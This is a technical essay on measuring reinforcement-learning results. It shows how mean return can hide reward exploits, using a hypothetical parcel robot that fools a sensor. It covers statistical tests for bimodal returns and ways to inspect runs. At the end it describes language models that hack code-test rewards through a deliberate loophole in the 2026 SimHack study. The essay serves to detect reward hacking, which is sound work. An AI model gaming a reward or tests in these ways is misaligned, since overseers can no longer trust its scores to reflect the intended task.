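| Measure | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 110 | 130 |
| Median return | 101 | 106 |
| Interquartile mean | 102 | 114 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 32 | 47 |
| Mean return of delivering runs | 100 | 100 |
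| Mean number of parcels delivered | 90 | 70 |

With about 63 runs of each algorithm, a two-sided test of return at the 5% level has 80% power to declare B better. Doubling the number of runs raises the power to about 98%. Using more seeds, as advised, would make researchers more certain of this result but would not help them understand what it means. If they counted delivered parcels instead, about 62 runs of each algorithm would give the test 80% power to declare A better.

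The verdict for B is correct if the question is which algorithm obtains more of the specified reward. It is also useful to a team that wants to find flaws in a reward before relying on it, since B exposes this flaw three times as often. But A is the better choice for a warehouse that needs to move parcels, because a newly trained robot has a 90% chance of delivering with A and a 70% chance with B. A researcher would also be wrong to conclude from the verdict that a new component of B improves parcel handling, because the runs that deliver are equally good under both algorithms. If the designers repaired the sensor, these results would give no reason to expect B to keep its lead.

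The other criteria that Colas and colleagues listed would not reliably help. Lower variance favours A here, but a third algorithm that found the exploit in every run would have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. Its worst run would usually score above 170. It would beat A on the mean, the variance and the minimum without delivering a parcel.

Krakovna and colleagues recognise this limit to their own defence, warning that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm may come closer to the intended outcome. In the example, each increase in q raises the mean return but lowers the number of parcels delivered, which is 100 · (1 − q), so return becomes a more misleading guide to deliveries as the algorithm gets better at finding the exploit.

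It is fair to blame the benchmark, but someone has to find the fault before anyone can fix it. The training runs in a comparison are a good place to look, and a researcher who keeps only their returns may miss the evidence. The reproducibility papers also aimed to do more than rank search programs. Henderson and colleagues describe benchmark tasks as proxies for real-world applications and suggest that new papers should explain where a method would be useful. To judge that, a researcher needs to know whether the robot delivers parcels.

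### Which explanations fit the record

Colas and colleagues compared SAC and TD3 on one task, with 192 runs of each algorithm, so neither pooling across tasks nor a shortage of runs can explain why they recorded only returns. Nagarajan and colleagues did not rank algorithms, and they studied the effects of randomness instead of trying to average them away. But both papers treated a run's score as its performance. Of the stated positions, this definition fits the widest range of studies, although no researcher is on record as rejecting measures of strategy because of it.

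The evidence also supports two narrower explanations. Researchers said they wanted to compare algorithms, which explains why they needed a measure that could rank them. They also said they treated seeds as noise, which explains much of the averaging. Pooling and the computing demands of runs shaped the tools of 2021, but they came too late or applied too narrowly to explain why the field originally chose return.

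Researchers may have kept measuring return because behaviour is hard to label, but this is a conjecture. It would explain why they described odd strategies more often than they counted them, though it may also never have occurred to them to count. Professional incentives may have contributed too, which is also a conjecture. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that researchers would evaluate their work more rigorously if conferences and reviewers required it, and mention that the 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked whether papers reported error bars. A researcher could satisfy that request by putting an interval around the mean return, without watching an agent.

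## What produces two clusters of returns

Returns can hint at strategy, though they are a poor guide to it. If most runs of an algorithm score near 100, a few score near 200 and none fall in between, the two groups have probably learned different strategies. Colas and colleagues noticed what looked like a second peak in their 42 DDPG returns but did not investigate its cause. An exploit can produce a second cluster, but there are at least four other possible causes, and some exploits produce no second cluster.

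### Returns as a mixture of strategies

Suppose that a run learns strategy k with probability wₖ, and that the returns of runs with that strategy have mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ. The return distribution is then a mixture,

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x),

where fₖ is the distribution for strategy k alone. The overall mean is μ = Σ wₖmₖ.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts. A return R differs from the overall mean partly because it differs from the mean of its own strategy, and partly because that strategy's mean differs from the overall one:

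R − μ = (R − mₖ) + (mₖ − μ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over runs gives the squares of the two terms plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because within each strategy the differences R − mₖ average to zero. This leaves

Var(R) = Σ wₖsₖ² + Σ wₖ(mₖ − μ)².

The first sum is the variance within strategies and the second is the variance between them. If runs learn one of two strategies whose mean returns differ by Δ, and a share w of runs learns the second, the variance between strategies simplifies to w(1 − w)Δ².

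In a tenth of runs of the parcel task, the agent waves a parcel at the sensor and scores 100 points more than in runs where it delivers. The variance within strategies is 10² = 100, and the variance between them is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100² = 900. The difference in strategy therefore accounts for nine tenths of the total variance of 1,000, which gives the standard deviation of about 32 from the first section. Removing all the variation within each strategy would only lower the standard deviation to 30, while removing the exploit would lower it to 10.

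The variance between strategies is largest when half the runs find the exploit, and falls to zero when all or none of them do. So if the standard deviation shrinks after a change to the algorithm, a researcher can't tell whether more runs now do the intended job or more exploit the sensor.

### When two strategies make two peaks

Two strategies with different average returns do not always produce two visible peaks. A mixture of two equally common normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This rule dates back to at least 1904, and *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof.

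The proof uses the fact that a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. Halfway between two equal curves, one falls as fast as the other rises, so their sum is flat there. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at that point, so it is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer, both curves bend downwards and the point is the top of a single peak.

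Schilling and colleagues apply the rule to a textbook example of two peaks, the heights of men and women. In a survey of Americans in their twenties, the mean heights were 69.3 and 64.1 inches, a difference of 5.2 inches. Given the standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75 inches, the means would have to differ by about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks. So the combined distribution has one peak, although it contains two distinct groups.

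The means have to be further apart when one group is rarer, because the slope of the larger curve can swamp the smaller peak. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, give a condition that covers this case. Let d be the difference between the means in standard deviations, and let q = √(1 − 4/d²). For two groups with equal spread and d greater than 2, their condition amounts to this: there are two peaks only if the larger group outnumbers the smaller by a factor of less than

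[(1 − q)/(1 + q)] · exp(qd²/2).

The table applies the condition to the parcel task, where the standard deviation within each strategy is 10 and honest runs average 100.

| Share of runs with the exploit | Difference needed for two peaks, in standard deviations | Exploit return needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 120 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 124 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 127 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 133 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 136 |
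| 1% | 4.1 | 141 |

With an exploit return of 200, the means are ten standard deviations apart, so the distribution has a second peak however rare the exploit is in practice, though the researcher still needs enough runs to see it. If the exploit returned 125 instead and a tenth of runs found it, even unlimited runs would show only one peak with a slightly heavy right side. Ray and Lindsay point out that a distribution with this shape may contain two normally distributed groups or a single group that is not normally distributed.

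Small samples can also show a second peak that isn't real. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a photograph from 1914 in which 175 students stand in columns by height. The columns seem to form two peaks, even though all the students were men.

### Two peaks in 59 control tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from MuJoCo and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each run lasted 10 million steps for PPO and 1 million for SAC. The return distributions were roughly normal, skewed with one peak, or bimodal. Only about 32% showed no significant departure from a normal distribution on the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of normality.

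The other 68% were not all bimodal, because a skewed distribution with one peak can also fail the test. Tanaka and Mahmood sorted the shapes by eye and do not report how many had two peaks. They also analysed returns, not strategies, so their data cannot show which peaks correspond to different behaviour.

Tanaka and Mahmood's clearest example of two peaks is PPO on pendulum-swingup, in which the agent must swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed and scored close to zero. They use this case to criticise the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, because that range excluded the failed runs.

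The mixture model shows that this problem is general. If returns vary little within each group, the smaller group lies (1 − w)Δ from the overall mean, and the standard deviation is √(w(1 − w)) · Δ. That distance exceeds the standard deviation whenever w is below one half, so a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean leaves out the smaller group. In the parcel task, the range runs from about 78 to 142 and excludes the exploits at 200.

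Tanaka and Mahmood define a run's performance as its average return over every episode of training, not just the last ones. A parcel robot that delivered for the first half of training and waved for the second would average about 150, although its final return was 200. If runs switched at different times, their averages could fall anywhere between the two clusters.

Tanaka and Mahmood also calculated some results from the last 100,000 steps. On 21 tasks where all four algorithms in one comparison made reasonable progress, the middle 90% of PPO runs covered an average of 29% of the possible score range when measured over all of training, and 33% at the end. For SAC the figures were 20% and 25%. Runs of a third algorithm, TD-MPC, varied slightly less at the end, so averaging over all of training does not always understate the differences between runs.

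### Runs that never learn

A cluster of failed runs is easiest to recognise when its returns are close to those of an agent that acts at random. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plots 100 returns for each of several algorithms and reports that the returns of one, SBEED, often had two peaks because a sizeable share of runs never did better than random actions.

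Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, investigated why such runs fail. They trained a relative of DDPG that controls simulated robots from images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks known for high variance. On a walking task, most runs ended with similar scores, but several had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never did.

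The researchers first tested whether unlucky starts explained the low scores. They trained ten pairs of runs in which both members had the same initial weights and the same early experience. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Ten pairs are too few to exclude a weak effect, but a bad start clearly did not guarantee a low score. This is compatible with Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that changing only the initial weights can produce a large spread in scores. Any source of randomness, including the initial weights, can change the course of training, so runs that start with the same weights can still end with different scores.

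Performance declined gradually when Bjorck and colleagues replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, so the task was not too sensitive to individual mistakes. Pretraining the network to interpret images did not remove the variation.

The cause they did find was how the network produces actions. Its last step passes a number z through the function a = tanh(z), which keeps each action between −1 and 1. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to the slope of this function, 1 − a², which falls from 1 at z = 0 to less than 0.0002 at z = 5. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the robot was pushing its joints about as hard as it could and the updates were too small to change this. All runs seemed to start this way, but in most of them the actions later became smaller.

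Bjorck and colleagues then tested the explanation by preventing z from becoming so large. One fix rescales the inputs to the network's last layer to a fixed length. On the walking task, this raised the average return from 769 to 957 and cut the standard deviation from 350 to 8. Combining several fixes gave an average of 964 over 40 seeds. If about 24% of runs scored around 140 and the rest scored 964, the mean and standard deviation would match the original ones. This is only a reconstruction, since the low runs did not all have the same score, but it suggests that a minority of failures could account for nearly all of the original spread.

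The same explanation does not cover every failure. When Tanaka and Mahmood applied similar fixes to PPO and SAC, the differences between runs generally narrowed for PPO but not for SAC. Bjorck and colleagues found another problem on tasks that rarely give a reward, including pendulum-swingup. Their agent estimates future reward with two networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating it. If one network outputs zero on these tasks, training pushes the other towards zero as well, and both can get stuck there.

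Averaging the two estimates during part of the training did not help on pendulum-swingup when used alone. Combining it with extra training of the image-processing layers reduced the standard deviation from 284 to 24 across ten seeds. PPO does not use a pair of such estimates, so the 30% of PPO runs that failed on the same task must have an at least partly different cause.

### Runs that stop before a late jump

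Some runs in the lower cluster may only need more training. Of the four runs of the walking task that Bjorck and colleagues show in detail, one learned early, two learned late and one never learned. If training had stopped earlier, the two late learners would have looked like failures.

A strategy's onset is the training step at which it first becomes common in a run. Suppose that in the parcel task the one-in-ten chance of finding the exploit applies to each 10 million steps of training, and that a robot that finds it keeps using it. After 10 million steps, 10% of runs are in the upper cluster. After 20 million steps the share is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and after 100 million it is 65%. A researcher who stopped at 10 million steps might describe the exploit as a rare accident, even though the same algorithm finds it in most runs by 100 million.

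A lower cluster that shrinks as training continues is evidence of late learning. If it stays the same size, the runs may be stuck, or they may start learning even later. Learning curves help distinguish these cases because the runs that have already moved to the upper cluster show how sudden the jump is and when it tends to happen. Later work on language models has measured the onset of learning directly.

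### Local optima, alternative strategies and exploits

Runs that have learned something can still form separate clusters. A run in a poor local optimum usually scores above random play but below the best runs, and its learning curve levels off early. Sometimes a simple calculation reveals the strategy. In Humanoid, a tight cluster just above 5,000 probably consists of runs in which the robot stands still and collects the survival bonus. A local optimum can look like a failure to learn, because progress stops in both cases. Actions stuck at their limits, as in the failed walking runs, would point to a failure to learn.

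A second cluster may also come from agents that do the task in a different but valid way. In the Mountain Car example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a minority of agents had returns near −250. Each step normally gives a reward of −1, so these agents probably got out of the valley about 200 steps sooner than the rest, and nothing suggests that they exploited a flaw in the task.

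The best evidence of an exploit is a second measurement that conflicts with the return, such as the count of parcels at the bottom of the chute.

| Cause | Usual position of its cluster | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run never learned | Near the score of random actions | A flat learning curve, and sometimes actions stuck at their limits |
| Training stopped before a late jump | With the runs that have not yet jumped | The cluster shrinks when training continues |
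| Poor local optimum | Above random play and below the best runs | The curve levels off early, sometimes at a score that simple arithmetic can explain |
| Legitimate alternative | Above or below the main cluster | The intended result rises and falls with the return |
| Exploit | Often above intended play | A high return without the intended result |

### Why position alone does not decide

Exploits often form the upper cluster because training favours whatever earns more. A parcel robot that earns 100 points by delivering gains nothing by switching to a trick that earns 50, and one that starts with such a trick will usually abandon it if it learns to deliver. The exploits that survive until the end of training therefore tend to earn more than doing the task as intended. Failed runs form the lower cluster because they have not moved far from where they started.

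But neither rule is reliable. Some exploits trap an agent at a low score, as the reappearing bonus did in Bank Heist. An upper cluster can also come from agents that do the intended task well. If a few parcel robots learned to carry two parcels at a time, they would deliver about 200 per episode, twice as many as the ordinary robots, and score the same as the robots that wave, which deliver none. No analysis of the returns could separate the two high-scoring groups.

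The size of a cluster also doesn't show whether its robots do the intended task. Suppose that the task is to deliver parcels, and that 18 of 20 robots only wave a parcel and score about 200, while two deliver parcels and score about 100. The two that deliver form a small, lower-scoring cluster and look like failures. A researcher who discarded them as bad seeds would discard the only robots that do the task.

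### Exploits that leave a single cluster

If every run finds the exploit, the returns form a single cluster. All the parcel robots would score about 200 with a standard deviation of 10, and the algorithm would look both strong and reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood encountered the opposite case, in which nearly every run fails. They left 27 of the 48 DeepMind tasks out of one comparison of variation because such runs tend to have similar scores. In both cases, a narrow distribution shows only that the runs score alike. To detect a universal exploit from returns, a researcher would need an outside reference, such as the largest number of parcels the robot could carry in one episode.

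An exploit also doesn't show up in returns if it scores about the same as honest play, as in the boat race grid world. Other measurements can reveal such differences in behaviour. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) trained simulated cheetahs on randomly generated rewards and recorded where they ended up. Within each seed, the final positions fell into two groups, because some learned behaviours moved the cheetah forwards and others backwards. A reward for speed in either direction would have given both groups similar returns.

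Ray and Lindsay's result also applies to several measurements at once. If two strategies are equally common and have the same spread, they produce two peaks when the combined distance between their means exceeds two standard deviations. If the measurements are uncorrelated within each strategy, the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared separate distances. For example, if the strategies' means differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of two measurements, each measurement alone would show only one peak, but the combined distance is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1, which is just enough for two peaks. A researcher who recorded a second quantity alongside the return could therefore separate strategies that neither measurement separates alone.

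The remaining possibility is that the exploit is too rare to appear in the available runs. Even if it does appear, the plot may not show it. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* shows smoothed curves based on 250 returns each. At least one run on Mountain Car had a return of about −200, but according to a note on the plots, such runs were too rare to be visible in the curves. The shape of the distribution also changed with the task and the learning rate, so the absence of a second cluster under one setting is weak evidence that there is none under another.

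### Two clusters within one agent

The single number used for each run so far is an average over episodes, and one trained agent can behave differently from one episode to the next. To study this variation, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each. They then had each trained agent play 100 games and plotted each agent's scores separately.

Clary and colleagues found that on Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the algorithm A2C had two peaks, so the same agent had good games and bad games with few in between. The overall mean, 2,425, was one of the least common scores. The other two algorithms did not show this pattern, so they concluded that the game itself was probably not the cause. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when they pooled the scores of all ten agents, so the difference was between runs.

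Readers can't tell these cases apart from the pooled scores alone. Reporting only each agent's average would hide the two peaks on Q*bert, because averaging 100 games blends an agent's good and bad games into one number. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the scores from many games for each of a few agents, and point out that playing more games takes far less computation than training more agents.

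Bjorck and colleagues measured how much each kind of variation contributes. If a researcher trains N runs and tests each for M episodes, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_run/N + σ²_episode/(NM),

where σ²_run is the variance between runs and σ²_episode is the variance between episodes of the same agent. On the walking task, the difference between runs made up 98% of the variance of a single episode's score. On a task in which an arm has to reach a small target, it made up only 17%. Averaging ten episodes per run raised that share to 67%. On such a task, two clusters among single episodes could easily come from agents that all behave alike.

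In the parcel task, suppose all 20 robots learned the same policy, which delivers parcels in nine episodes out of ten and waves a parcel in the tenth. The average return is 110, as it was when a tenth of the robots waved every time. But each robot now averages roughly 110 over 100 test episodes, so the 20 returns form one cluster. The exploit is visible only in the scores for individual episodes, about ten of which are near 200 for each robot.

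## Testing for two clusters and inspecting the runs

A researcher with a list of final returns can plot them, test whether they form more than one cluster, and inspect the agents that produced them. Two clusters can have several causes, of which an exploit is only one, so the researcher has to inspect the agents to learn what they do. The plot and tests help the researcher choose which agents to inspect first.

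### Plotting every run

Here are the 20 parcel runs from the first section, with one dot per run.

| Return | Runs |
|---|---|
| 80–89 | ● ● ● |
| 90–99 | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 100–109 | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 110–119 | ● ● ● |
| 120–189 | |
| 190–199 | ● |
| 200–209 | ● |

Readers can see without a test that two runs stand apart. Plotting the runs as dots on a single line would work even better, because a histogram's shape depends on where its bins begin and a smoothed curve's shape depends on how much smoothing the software applies.

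Learning curves also show when a run separated from the others. Tanaka and Mahmood plot every run's curve and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. Those three runs are convenient to inspect first, but they would miss a high-scoring exploit found in fewer than 5% of runs.

The task's time limit can also hide a cluster. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with episode limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made the runs look better and more alike. An agent that needs 400 steps and an agent that never gets out of the valley both score −200 if the episode stops after 200 steps. If many returns exactly equal the score for running out of time, the researcher should evaluate the agents again with a longer limit.

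### Hartigan's dip test

The usual test for more than one peak comes from Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It measures how far the observed returns are from the nearest distribution with a single peak. If Fₙ(x) is the fraction of the n runs with returns of x or less, the dip is

D = min over G of max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|,

where G can be any cumulative distribution with one peak. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout, explains the calculation, which goes roughly as follows:

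1. Sort the returns and draw Fₙ, a staircase that rises by 1/n at each return.
2. Choose a trial position for the peak. A single-peaked distribution has a cumulative curve that gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
3. To the right of the peak, stretch the lowest curve that stays on or above the staircase and never gets steeper. To the left, do the same from below, with the highest curve that never gets flatter.
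4. Find the largest vertical gap between curve and staircase, and halve it, because shifting the curve by half the gap brings it as close as possible.
5. Repeat for other peak positions, requiring the two sides to join into one rising curve, and keep the smallest distance.

A researcher gets a p-value by comparing the observed dip with the dips of samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely. Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, defines the p-value as the probability that such a sample has a dip at least as large as the observed one. The standard table is based on about a million simulated samples for each sample size, according to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012).

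The uniform distribution is a borderline case because it has neither a dip nor a real peak. Hartigan and Hartigan chose it because, in large samples, it seems to be the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to distinguish from one with several peaks. This choice makes the test cautious. Normally distributed data should produce false positives less than 5% of the time, according to an MIT problem set, *18.465 PS3 Due Friday Feb. 27, 2015*. Cheng and Hall, in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, called the available versions "very conservative" and developed a recalibration.

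Because the dip test is cautious, it misses some real second peaks. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* simulated two equally large normal groups with 31,000 points in total. The test did not reliably reach significance until the means were about 2.4 to 2.5 standard deviations apart, although two peaks exist from 2 standard deviations onwards.

The dip test assumes that the runs are independent, but not that the returns in each cluster follow a bell curve. It needs at least four runs, because three different returns always have a dip of 1/6. With five runs the dip cannot exceed 0.20, and the 5% threshold is 0.186, so only an almost perfect split into two tight groups would be significant.

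### Why two exploits in 20 barely move the dip

In the parcel data, the largest gap between the staircase and the stretched curve is to the right of the peak. The staircase reaches 0.90 at a return of 119, stays flat until 193, where it rises to 0.95, and reaches 1 at 207. The stretched curve runs straight from 0.90 at 119 to 1 at 207, so just before 193 it is at 0.984 while the staircase is still at 0.90. The gap is 0.084, and the dip is half of that, 0.042.

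In the table for 20 runs in ClustPy, a software library for cluster analysis, the 5% threshold is 0.105 and the median dip of a uniform sample is 0.073. Our 20 runs have a dip of 0.042, which is below the first percentile of 0.047, so the p-value is above 0.99. The 18 delivering runs alone have a dip of 0.037, so the two exploits raised it by only 0.005.

This is because the dip measures vertical distance, in shares of runs, rather than the horizontal gap in points that people notice. A separate cluster that holds a share w of the runs can produce a dip of at most about w/2, however far it is from the other runs. For two runs in 20, the limit is 0.05. If the exploits had scored 1,993 and 2,007, the dip would have been 0.0496.

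At least five of the 20 runs would have to find the exploit for the dip to reach the threshold of 0.105. The threshold falls slowly as runs are added. With 100 runs it is 0.051, and the dip would still fall just short if ten runs found the exploit, even if all ten had the same return. The complete return distribution of the parcel task, with exploits in a tenth of runs and some spread in their scores, has a dip of about 0.027. It would take about 380 runs for the threshold to fall that low.

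### Comparing one component with two

Another approach is to fit two models to the returns and see whether the more complicated one earns its extra parameters. One model is a single normal distribution. The other is a mixture of two,

f(x) = (1 − w) · N(x; μ₁, σ²) + w · N(x; μ₂, σ²),

where N is the normal density, w is the share of runs in the second component, μ₁ and μ₂ are the component means and σ is a shared standard deviation. Software chooses the parameters that maximise the likelihood L, which is the probability density of the observed returns under the model. The mixture can always fit at least as well, so an information criterion adds a penalty for each parameter. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

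BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of runs. The model with the lower BIC wins. For the parcel runs:

| Model | Parameters | −2 ln L | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 2 | 194.7 | 6.0 | 200.7 |
| Two with a shared spread | 4 | 159.8 | 12.0 | 171.8 |

The mixture fits better than a single normal curve by about 29. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of mutant rice that used the same comparison, treats a difference above 10 as strong evidence for two components. So this method easily detects the two exploits that the dip test misses. It is sensitive to how far apart the returns are, because a single normal curve makes returns of 193 and 207 extremely unlikely.

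For the same reason, the test can count one odd run as a group. Without run 16, only one of the remaining 19 runs is an exploit, yet the mixture still scores better by about 24. This is good evidence that one normal distribution does not fit, but an outlier or a long tail would also explain that. With enough runs, two components will usually score better on any skewed distribution, even one with a single peak, and Tanaka and Mahmood found that most of their return distributions were not normal.

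Small samples can also hide two clusters that are close together. If the exploits had scored 118 and 132, the test would have selected the single normal distribution. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* names limited sample size as a major challenge for this kind of analysis, and its simulations used 100 or 3,000 samples, far more than the number of runs in most reinforcement learning studies. The shared standard deviation in the formula is also a precaution. With separate standard deviations, the software can centre one component on a single run and shrink its spread towards zero, which makes the likelihood grow without limit.

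Outside reinforcement learning, *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) evaluated the dip test, a mixture comparison using a related criterion, and the bimodality coefficient, which is calculated from a distribution's skewness and kurtosis (the weight of its tails). *Good things peak in pairs* concludes from this evaluation that neither the dip test nor the coefficient is perfectly sensitive and specific. It recommends looking at the skewness, kurtosis and plot when the two disagree.

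The bimodality coefficient and the dip test disagree about the parcel runs. The coefficient is 0.77, well above the customary threshold of 0.555, but the dip test is nowhere near significant. Strong skew can also raise the coefficient. For example, the square of a normal variable has a single peak and a coefficient of 0.6.

### A rule for claiming two clusters

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 tasks in which several agents partly cooperate and partly compete. When the final returns of different seeds seem to form two clusters, Pant and Yu require a dip test before anyone reports the pattern. A paper may claim that training converges to two outcomes only if p is below 0.05. They consider the test usable from 10 runs and comfortable from 16.

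They applied the rule to three related algorithms on a task called PlatformEcosystem, using 16 returns for each algorithm. The returns appeared by eye to fall into a low cluster and a high one, with none in between.

| Algorithm | Dip | p-value | Published description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 | Bimodal convergence |
| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 | Bimodal convergence |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 | High-variance unimodal returns |

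The rule guards against explanations invented after the fact. People readily see clusters in 16 random numbers, and later papers can cite a mechanism as fact when the original paper called it only plausible. In another case, Pant and Yu suspected that agents were settling on two different levels of appropriation, a measure of what they take for themselves. The dip test on 30 seeds gave p = 0.88, and they withdrew the explanation.

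However, the rule cannot detect small minorities. With 10 runs, the smaller cluster must contain at least three before the dip can be significant, and with 16 runs at least four. In the withdrawn case, the dip was 0.055, but three of the 30 seeds could still have settled at a completely different level. A researcher who followed the rule for the parcel robot could not report two clusters, despite the plot above.

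The description of M3DDPG is also stronger than its test supports. A p-value of 0.349 means that the data are compatible with a single peak, but it is not evidence that there is one, let alone that all 16 runs learned the same strategy. The dip of 0.088 is close to the largest value possible if three of the 16 runs were separate from the rest. The rule allows a better wording for such cases, "consistent with unimodality, further investigation required".

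A significant result also needs careful interpretation. Pant and Yu got 16 returns per algorithm by pooling agents trained with different reward settings, so the clusters could partly reflect the settings rather than the seeds. They also searched hundreds of combinations of task, algorithm and reward for strange distributions and tested only the strangest. This raises the chance of a false positive, though the test is conservative, which offsets some of the increase.

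### Inspecting the runs

With 20 runs, the researcher can inspect them all. With hundreds, it makes sense to inspect every run from a small cluster, a random sample from the large one, and any runs that lie between them. Runs between the clusters may mix strategies. For example, a parcel robot with a return of 150 might deliver in half its episodes and wave in the other half. The random sample could catch an exploit that earns about 100 points, which would otherwise be hidden among the deliveries.

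One video per cluster is not enough, because runs with poor scores can fail in different ways. On Cliff World, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found that some DQN agents jumped off the cliff and others got stuck in a corner in every episode.

The people labeling the videos should not see the scores. Someone who knows that a robot scored 207 will look for a trick, and someone who knows that it scored 101 may stop paying attention. The researcher should write down the categories in advance, shuffle the videos, and have two people separately label several episodes of each robot. The two should discuss each disagreement, because their overall agreement rate can be misleading when a strategy is rare. If two of the 20 robots use exploits and only one viewer spots them, the viewers still agree on the other 18.

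The next step is to measure the intended goal separately, for example by counting the parcels at the bottom of the chute. A program can do this for every run, including those that nobody watched. The count also shows whether a robot that waves a parcel around still delivers it, which may be unclear from video.

Finally, the researcher removes the suspected flaw, for example by moving the sensor out of the parcel robot's reach, and evaluates the same policies again without further training. The researcher must also test some policies that are known to deliver parcels, to check that the change has not disrupted every policy.

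| Check on a run that scored about 200 | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Video without scores | The robot waves a parcel | Its behaviour differs from delivering, but the source of its points is still uncertain |
| Parcel count | About 200 | It has found a better way to deliver |
| Parcel count | About 0 | Its return does not come from deliveries |
| Sensor moved | Its return drops to about 0 and delivering runs keep about 100 | Its return depended on the flaw |
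| Sensor moved | Its return stays near 200 | The points have another source, legitimate or not |
| Sensor moved | Delivering runs also collapse | The change disrupted the robots in general, so the test is inconclusive |

Retraining with the sensor repaired shows whether the algorithm then learns to deliver or finds another exploit. Retraining can also rule out a mistaken explanation. Pant and Yu considered three explanations for training failures in one group of algorithms, two involving the reward and one the learning rate. They trained 135 new runs with different rewards and learning rates, and rejected all three explanations because every run failed at the same step.

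A researcher can also test a suspected flaw by scripting the behaviour instead of using a trained agent. Pant and Yu programmed an agent to stop cooperating partway through an episode and checked whether it gained at its partners' expense. It never did in 504 tests, but reducing cooperation gradually produced gains of at most 0.41% on 6 of the 20 tasks. A scripted robot that waves a parcel would show that the sensor can be fooled, but not how many trained robots fool it.

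### From labels to a frequency

Suppose that the checks confirm that runs 7 and 16 exploit the sensor and that the other 18 deliver. The estimated frequency of the exploit is 2/20, or 10%. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the frequency at which two or more exploits in 20 runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the frequency at which two or fewer would:

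P(X ≥ 2) = 0.025 at p ≈ 0.012, and P(X ≤ 2) = 0.025 at p ≈ 0.317.

With 2 exploits in 20 runs, the estimated rate is 10% and the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −3% to 23%, which includes impossible values. The quadratic interval, recommended over this shortcut in the MIT notes on the dip table, gives about 3% to 30%. It is slightly narrower than the exact interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage. With 20 exploits in 200 runs, the estimate would still be 10%, but the exact interval would shrink to about 6% to 15%.

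These figures are valid only if the 20 runs include every seed the researcher trained and the labels are correct. If the researcher inspected only some of the runs in the lower cluster, then at least two runs learned the exploit. If all 20 runs are labelled, the researcher can report that 18 robots delivered parcels and two waved them at the sensor. The researcher can also report that the algorithm learns the exploit in an estimated 10% of runs, with a 95% interval from 1% to 32%.

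## Recording strategies directly in language-model training

A researcher has to watch a parcel robot, or count its parcels separately, to find out what it has learned. When a language model learns to write code, its behaviour in each episode is text that a program can run and label by strategy. Since late 2025, several research groups have used such labels to record what each training run learned as well as how much reward it earned.

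### How tests become a reward

A language model first learns by predicting text. Many developers then train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as programming exercises. At each step the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program tests every answer and awards points. An episode is a single answer, so its return is simply its reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind all the language-model counts below, an answer with reward r gets the advantage

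a = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for answers to the same problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, deliberately left a loophole in the tests. Their reward is

r = 0.5 · C + 3 · max(T, L),

where C is 1 if the code compiles, T is 1 if it passes the full set of tests, and L is 1 if it passes a weaker check that the loophole exposes. Each is otherwise 0. A correct solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5 points, and a wrong answer that compiles earns 0.5. If every answer compiles, a model that solves 60% of the problems averages 2.3 points, and so does a model that hacks 60% and solves none.

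*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the share of answers that the tests accept, p, into correct and hacked answers, so p = p_correct + p_hacked. The hacked share of accepted answers is q = p_hacked / p. Reward depends only on p, so it does not determine q.

### 325 runs with every answer labelled

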